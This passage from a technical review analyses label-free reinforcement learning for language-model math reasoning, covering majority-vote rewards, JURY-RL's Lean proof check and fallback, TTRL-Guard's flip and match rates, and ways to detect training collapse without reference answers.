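Suppose a confirmed rollout counts as five votes. If the check confirms three of the four correct rollouts in the test case and one of the nine wrong ones, the correct answer wins by 16 votes to 13. If it confirms the same three correct rollouts but two wrong ones, the wrong answer wins by 17 to 16. A lone correct rollout, even if confirmed, would lose to nine unconfirmed wrong ones by nine votes to five.

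The outcome therefore depends on how often the check confirms the popular mistake. Running code catches arithmetic errors reliably, but if the code repeats a misreading of the problem, it will confirm the wrong answer.

### Requiring a proof

JURY-RL, by Chen and colleagues, uses the strictest check. It rewards the rollouts that gave the majority answer only if a proof of that answer passes verification in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Software first translates the problem and the answer into a formal statement and checks that the translation is faithful. A theorem prover then searches for a proof.

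If the proof succeeds, the rewards are the same as in TTRL. A failed proof is ambiguous because the answer may be wrong, the translation may be faulty, or the prover may have missed a proof that exists. After a failed proof, JURY-RL stops rewarding the majority answer and ranks the remaining answers by how common each is among them.

Let v be the majority's vote share. For each minority rollout, let $z_i$ be the fraction of the other minority rollouts that give the same answer, and let $\bar z$ be the average of these fractions. With c = 0.01, the fallback reward is

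$$r_i=\begin{cases}-cv+cv^2 & \text{majority answer}\\ v(z_i-\bar z)+cv^2 & \text{minority answer}\end{cases}$$

In the first example, eight rollouts answered 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9, 20 and 6. Suppose Lean can't confirm 12. The vote share is 3/8. Each rollout that answered 15 matches one of the four other minority rollouts, so its $z_i$ is 0.25. The other three match none, so the mean $\bar z$ is 0.1.

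| Rollouts | Fallback reward | Advantage | Advantage with TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with 12 | −0.002 | −0.06 | +1.29 |
| Two with 15 | +0.058 | +1.59 | −0.77 |
| One each with 9, 20 and 6 | −0.036 | −0.99 | −0.77 |

If 15 is correct, this is close to what a gold label would do. But if 9 is correct, it gets a larger penalty than with TTRL. The fallback protects a minority answer only if it appears more than once.

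When no two minority answers match, the fallback rewards every minority answer and penalizes the majority answer. If seven of eight rollouts agree, the eighth gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, even if the eighth made an arithmetic error. When all the rollouts agree on an unproved answer, every reward is zero, so the fallback can't move the model away from that answer.

Chen and colleagues multiply the reward by v so that the correction is strongest when the model is most confidently wrong. This has no effect in GRPO, because every term contains the factor v and dividing by the standard deviation removes it.

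### Errors and costs of the proof check

A computer-checked proof establishes only the formal statement, so if the translation changes the problem, Lean may confirm an answer that is wrong for the original question. On the training set, 84.5% of the answers the check accepted were correct (its precision), and it accepted 88.0% of the correct answers (its recall). A language model acting as judge had lower precision, at 75.9%, but higher recall, at 96.1%.

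At the proof check's rates, about a quarter of wrong majority answers would pass, and training would reinforce them as TTRL does. If 60% of majority answers are correct, about a fifth of the failed checks would involve a correct majority. In those cases, the fallback may strongly reinforce a wrong minority answer.

JURY-RL limits the work by checking one answer per group instead of every distinct answer. Six passes through 7,500 problems still require about 45,000 checks, each of which may involve translation and a search for a proof. A developer also needs a translation model, a prover, and problems that the software can state formally. The method needs no answer key, but it uses far more outside information than a vote.

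Checking the runner-up whenever the majority answer fails would add at most one check per group. It could confirm a correct minority answer, whereas the fallback selects a minority answer to reward without verifying it.

### Coverage compared with gold labels

Despite these errors, all three models had higher average pass@k when trained with JURY-RL than with gold labels. The table uses the same five mathematics benchmarks and values of k as the earlier comparisons.

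| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Gold label | JURY-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.6 | 52.5 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.3 | 42.2 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.8 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |

The Llama result is the most interesting because both majority voting and gold labels lowered that model's coverage. The fallback probably explains part of the difference. When all the rollouts are wrong, gold labels produce no update, while the fallback shifts probability away from the most common mistake. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that pass@256 rose when they trained only on problems with no correct rollouts. The fallback may also raise pass@k just by keeping the model's answers spread out.

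The evidence on pass@1 is less consistent. Chen and colleagues report that JURY-RL beat gold labels by 1.5 to 2.3 points on average in the same comparison as the pass@k scores. But when the individual benchmark scores in their main results are averaged, JURY-RL has a smaller lead on Qwen3-1.7B-Base (39.1% to 38.7%) and the Llama model (32.8% to 32.0%), and it scored lower than gold labels on Qwen2.5-7B (46.9% to 48.4%).

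### Two identical rewards with different results

To test the fallback, Chen and colleagues kept the proof check and changed what happens when it fails. The figures are averages over nine benchmarks and three models.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Proof check, then JURY-RL's fallback | 37.1 |
| Proof check, then no reward | 35.8 |
| Proof check, then reward a random candidate answer | 31.7 |
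| Proof check, then reward the majority | 31.0 |
| Majority vote without a proof check | 35.0 |

The last two rows should be the same. If the proof succeeds, the majority gets a reward of 1, and if it fails, the majority still gets a reward of 1. In symbols, with δ equal to 1 for a successful proof and 0 otherwise,

$$\delta\,\mathbf{1}\{a_i=\hat a\}+(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{1}\{a_i=\hat a\}=\mathbf{1}\{a_i=\hat a\}$$

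The proof has no influence on the reward, yet the MATH-500 scores differ greatly on two of the three models:

| Model | Majority vote | Proof check, then reward the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 59.6 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 48.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 51.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that rewarding an unverified majority answer after a failed proof speeds up collapse. That can't explain the gap, because plain majority voting rewards the same answers. Unless the runs differed in some other setting, the gap must come from variation between runs or from the choice of checkpoint.

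Checkpoint choice is a plausible explanation. The plain majority-vote scores match those of Ye and colleagues, who evaluated collapsing baselines at their best checkpoint. If the other row comes from the end of training, the table compares a model before its collapse with one after it. Both Qwen models in that row scored zero on the two AIME sets, which is consistent with a collapse. But their GSM8K scores were normal, so they can't have been giving the same answer to every question.

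Ordinary variation between stable runs is probably too small to produce such a gap. When Mehrish and Vascon trained each model three times with majority voting on MATH-500, the standard deviation never exceeded 1.1 points. Chen and colleagues report margins of error of about one point for these two Qwen3 scores, but those margins appear to reflect repeated sampling from a trained model, not repeated training, so they can't rule out variation between runs either.

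On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, JURY-RL beats plain majority voting by 6.8 points on MATH-500, but two versions with identical rewards differ by an unexplained 18.4 points. The ablation therefore can't show how much the fallback contributes. Running each version with several seeds and choosing checkpoints by the same rule would give a fairer estimate.

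## How can collapse be noticed when there are no labels to check against?

Without labels, a developer can see that a model's answers are converging but usually can't tell whether they are correct. The clearest label-free sign of failure is the model giving the same answer to many unrelated problems. Most other signs only indicate when a closer check is worthwhile, and that check requires at least a few reference answers.

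### Why the reward gives no warning

With majority voting, the average reward is the majority answer's average vote share, so it rises whenever agreement rises. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) simulated majority-vote training on problems with two possible answers, varying only the number of problems between runs. With fewer problems, the reward rose and accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. The reward rose faster with more problems, reaching 0.999, but accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level.

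A sudden jump in reward is more informative than a high value, but it isn't reliable either. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, accuracy collapsed on DAPO just as the reward jumped. When the same method was used to train on AIME 2024, the reward also approached its maximum, but accuracy stayed high. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes a spike in reward followed by a decline for Qwen2.5-1.5B on science questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also got worse on mathematics while its reward increased.

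Other vote statistics for a single problem have the same weakness. If 22 of 32 rollouts give the answer 12 and the other ten give 15, the vote share and answer entropy are the same whichever answer is correct. Wang and colleagues conclude that a decisive majority for a wrong answer can look highly reliable and that, in general, nobody can identify it without outside supervision. A large vote share shows only that another set of rollouts would probably produce the same label.

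### What can be measured without labels

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Growing agreement on each problem | Whether the majority is right |
| Changes of the majority answer | A close contest between answers | A wrong answer that leads from the start |
| Distinct answers per problem | Loss of minority answers | Whether those answers were correct |
| Majority answers across problems | One answer taking over | Errors that differ between problems |
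| Token entropy | More predictable text | Identical answers after varied text |
| Response length | Shortened reasoning or repetition | Collapse at a normal length |
| Drift from the starting model | A sudden change in behaviour | Whether the change is an improvement |

Comparing majority answers across problems can also reveal collapse, because unrelated problems should rarely share an answer. About 2.4% of the MATH training problems have the answer "1". If "1" became the majority answer on 20% of them, many of those labels would almost certainly be wrong, even if we couldn't tell which ones. This check would have caught the run in which Ye and colleagues' model answered "1" to nearly everything.

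Checking whether a model's answers vary across problems can't catch every shared error. Ding trained a small Transformer to judge which of two sums of three digits was larger, and added a bonus for keeping the two possible answers balanced across problems. The network stopped giving the same answer to every problem, but it became confident in a pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

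Response length and token entropy are harder to interpret. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), responses grew longer with gold labels and shorter with majority voting, while rewarding low entropy made the model repeat itself up to the length limit. But shorter responses can also come with better accuracy, as on the easiest MATH-500 problems. An alarm for low token entropy would have missed the DAPO collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, because the model wrote almost random text before its standard answer. Drift from the starting model rose sharply in that run, but only once accuracy had started to fall.

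Checking whether the final answer follows from the reasoning could also help detect collapse. In one *Co-rewarding* example, the majority-vote model reasoned correctly and then answered "0". A program or another model could flag such a mismatch without knowing the correct answer, though it would miss an error in the reasoning.

### TTRL-Guard's two rates

Lin and colleagues developed TTRL-Guard to intervene during the extinction window, the early period in which correct answers still win some votes. It follows each problem through two rates:

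$$\mathrm{MR}_t=\max_a\frac{n_{a,t}}{K},\qquad \mathrm{FR}_t=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\mathbf{1}\{\hat a_s\ne\hat a_{s-1}\}$$

Here $n_{a,t}$ is the number of the K rollouts that give answer a in vote t, and $\hat a_t$ is the majority answer. The match rate MR is therefore the majority answer's share of the votes. In their introduction, Lin and colleagues also use "match rate" for the share of problems whose majority answer is correct, which would require labels. The flip rate FR is the fraction of the last W votes (5 by default) in which the majority answer changed.

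Frequent flips in the majority answer indicate that the top answers are nearly tied. If an unchanging model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45% of the time, the majority answer still differs between consecutive votes about 33% of the time with 63 rollouts, and 45% of the time with 15. The flip rate falls as the leading answer's share grows.

TTRL-Guard also permanently marks a problem as contested once its flip rate exceeds 0.3, and it tracks the problem's average match rate over the last five votes. Lin and colleagues consider the danger greatest when a contested problem's flip rate falls and its average match rate rises, because one answer is then taking over.

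Suppose a problem's correct answer is 15, but 12 gradually comes to win the majority vote, with 32 rollouts per vote. The last column gives the weight TTRL-Guard would put on the problem's update.

| Vote | Majority answer | Match rate | Flip rate | Average match rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.47 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
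| 4 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.63 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 12 | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 12 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The problem counts as contested from the third vote. By the ninth, the flip rate is zero and the answer 12 has 91% of the votes. Every number in the table would be the same if 12 were correct, so the two rates show that a contest is ending but not whether the winning answer is correct.

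The flip rate can also only be computed from repeated votes on the same problem. Lin and colleagues made 30 passes through MATH-500, so a history of five votes covers about a sixth of the run. In a single pass through a large dataset, each problem gets only one vote and so has no flip rate. Several of the collapses He and colleagues observed happened within one pass.

### Three interventions

TTRL-Guard first reduces the weight of updates on unstable problems. The weight is 1 − 0.5 × the flip rate, multiplied by 0.7 if the match rate is above 0.6 and the flip rate is above 0.3. Lin and colleagues describe this as scaling the reward, which would have no effect in GRPO because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. However, their combined objective applies the weight to the problem's loss, where it does have an effect.

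According to their abstract, the weight falls as the flip rate declines, but in the formula it rises. In the example, the weight is back to 1 by the ninth vote, when the wrong answer is strongest.

The second intervention gives some credit to minority answers with at least eight votes while the flip rate is above 0.3. TTRL-Guard computes a second loss that rewards only these answers and gives it up to 30% of the total weight. Suppose that in the fourth vote, the correct answer has 12 votes and the wrong one has 16. With GRPO's usual normalisation, TTRL would give each correct rollout an advantage of −1. With the second loss at its full 30% weight, the combined advantage is −0.31 before applying the first intervention's weight, compared with −0.93 for stray mistakes, so the correct answer is still penalised, but much less than the mistakes are.

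The third intervention skips updates on contested problems that appear to have settled. A problem qualifies if it has at least five votes and an average match rate above 0.5, as the example does from the sixth vote. TTRL-Guard skips each qualifying problem's update with probability 0.7, but skips no more than a quarter of the problems per step. This slows reinforcement of the wrong answer, but it equally slows reinforcement of a correct answer that has just become the majority on a contested problem.

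A wrong answer that leads from the start may never cause a flip. For problems without a flip, TTRL-Guard multiplies the weight by 0.85 once the average match rate exceeds 0.6, at most five times per problem. It does the same for problems with a stable correct majority.

Across four benchmarks, TTRL-Guard raised average pass@1 from TTRL's 24.1% to 29.2% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 42.3% to 45.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 57.6% to 59.7% on Qwen3-4B. The largest relative gain that Lin and colleagues highlight is 54%, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where the score rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, or about two and a half more problems out of 30.

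With TTRL-Guard instead of TTRL, the share of MATH-500 problems on which accuracy declined noticeably fell from 60.2% to 28.0% for the Llama model and from 15.8% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But on the most seriously degraded problems, the Llama model's accuracy fell by an average of 75 points with TTRL-Guard, compared with 63 with TTRL. The method seems to protect many problems but not the worst cases. Without pass@k results, it's unclear how many rare correct answers the models can still produce.

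Tuning TTRL-Guard requires labels, even though running it does not. Lin and colleagues compared settings by pass@1 and by the ratio of learned to degraded problems, and both measures require reference answers. They also warn that settings tuned on one dataset may do worse on another.

### Letting a model collapse on purpose

He et al. use collapse to choose which model to train with gold labels. They train each candidate on majority votes and record its Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts whose majority reward equals their gold reward. A later collapse suggests that the model's preferred answers are more often correct, so it should benefit more from reinforcement learning with gold labels.

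Across seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, later collapse correlated strongly with larger gains on AIME 2024 from one pass of gold-label training on DAPO-17k. The gap between an untrained model's pass@256 and pass@1 predicted those gains less reliably.

With settings chosen to speed up failure, the seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. The first three collapsed much earlier than the last four, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. Seven models are too few to show how well the test ranks similar candidates.

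The test used an estimated 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for gold-label training, which is 5.6 times as many. That estimate assumes 32 problems per step. With He and colleagues' default batch of 64, the ratio would be 2.8. Strong models take longer to test, and a model gets no score if it doesn't collapse during the run, like the fine-tuned Qwen model in their separate comparison of four models.

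He and colleagues list the test as requiring no reference answers. The training doesn't need them, but the measurement does, because the gold reward in the definition compares each rollout with the reference answer. A labelled sample of the training problems would be enough to estimate reward accuracy, but without labels nobody could tell when it dropped below 1%.

Checking whether one answer has taken over could replace this measurement, but it wouldn't always give the same result. A model that answers "1" to every MATH training problem is right on 2.4% of them, so its reward accuracy is also 2.4%, and by He and colleagues' definition it hasn't collapsed. A label-free version of the test would need its own comparison with the gains from gold-label training.

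Ding tried to predict collapse before reinforcement learning began, using how uncertain the small Transformer's answers were and how strongly an update on one problem changed its answers to other problems. The predictions ranked runs by risk fairly well, giving the collapsed run a higher risk than the stable one in about 87% of pairs. But when a risk above 50% was counted as a prediction of collapse, only 71% of predictions were correct, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe, judging by its initial measurements, collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test the method on pretrained language models.

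### What a small labelled set adds

A small set of labelled problems can show when to stop training, even if the reward never uses their labels. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes. Accuracy on the held-out problems peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on other test sets, so stopping there kept accuracy close to its best on all of them.

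A set that small can reveal a collapse but may miss a slow decline. At 40% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of problems is up to about four points, although comparing checkpoints on the same problems reduces the uncertainty.

Scoring the majority answers against a labelled sample of the training problems is also useful. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), pseudo-label accuracy kept falling before performance dropped sharply, so these scores might give an earlier warning. They can also reveal wrong answers that have become entrenched on the training problems, which held-out problems can't show directly. Held-out problems are still needed to detect damage elsewhere.

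Choosing a checkpoint by pass@1 alone can favour one that has lost many solutions. Zhou and colleagues' 4B model had a higher pass@1 after training on AIME 2024 than before, even though training had roughly halved its pass@16 on those problems.

The extra sampling takes relatively little compute if it isn't done at every step. Sampling 16 rollouts for each of 174 problems produces 2,784 rollouts, about as many as five or six training steps in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, where each step used 512. The same rollouts give a success rate for each problem, which can reveal collapse sooner than pass@16, because pass@16 barely drops until the correct answer has become rare.
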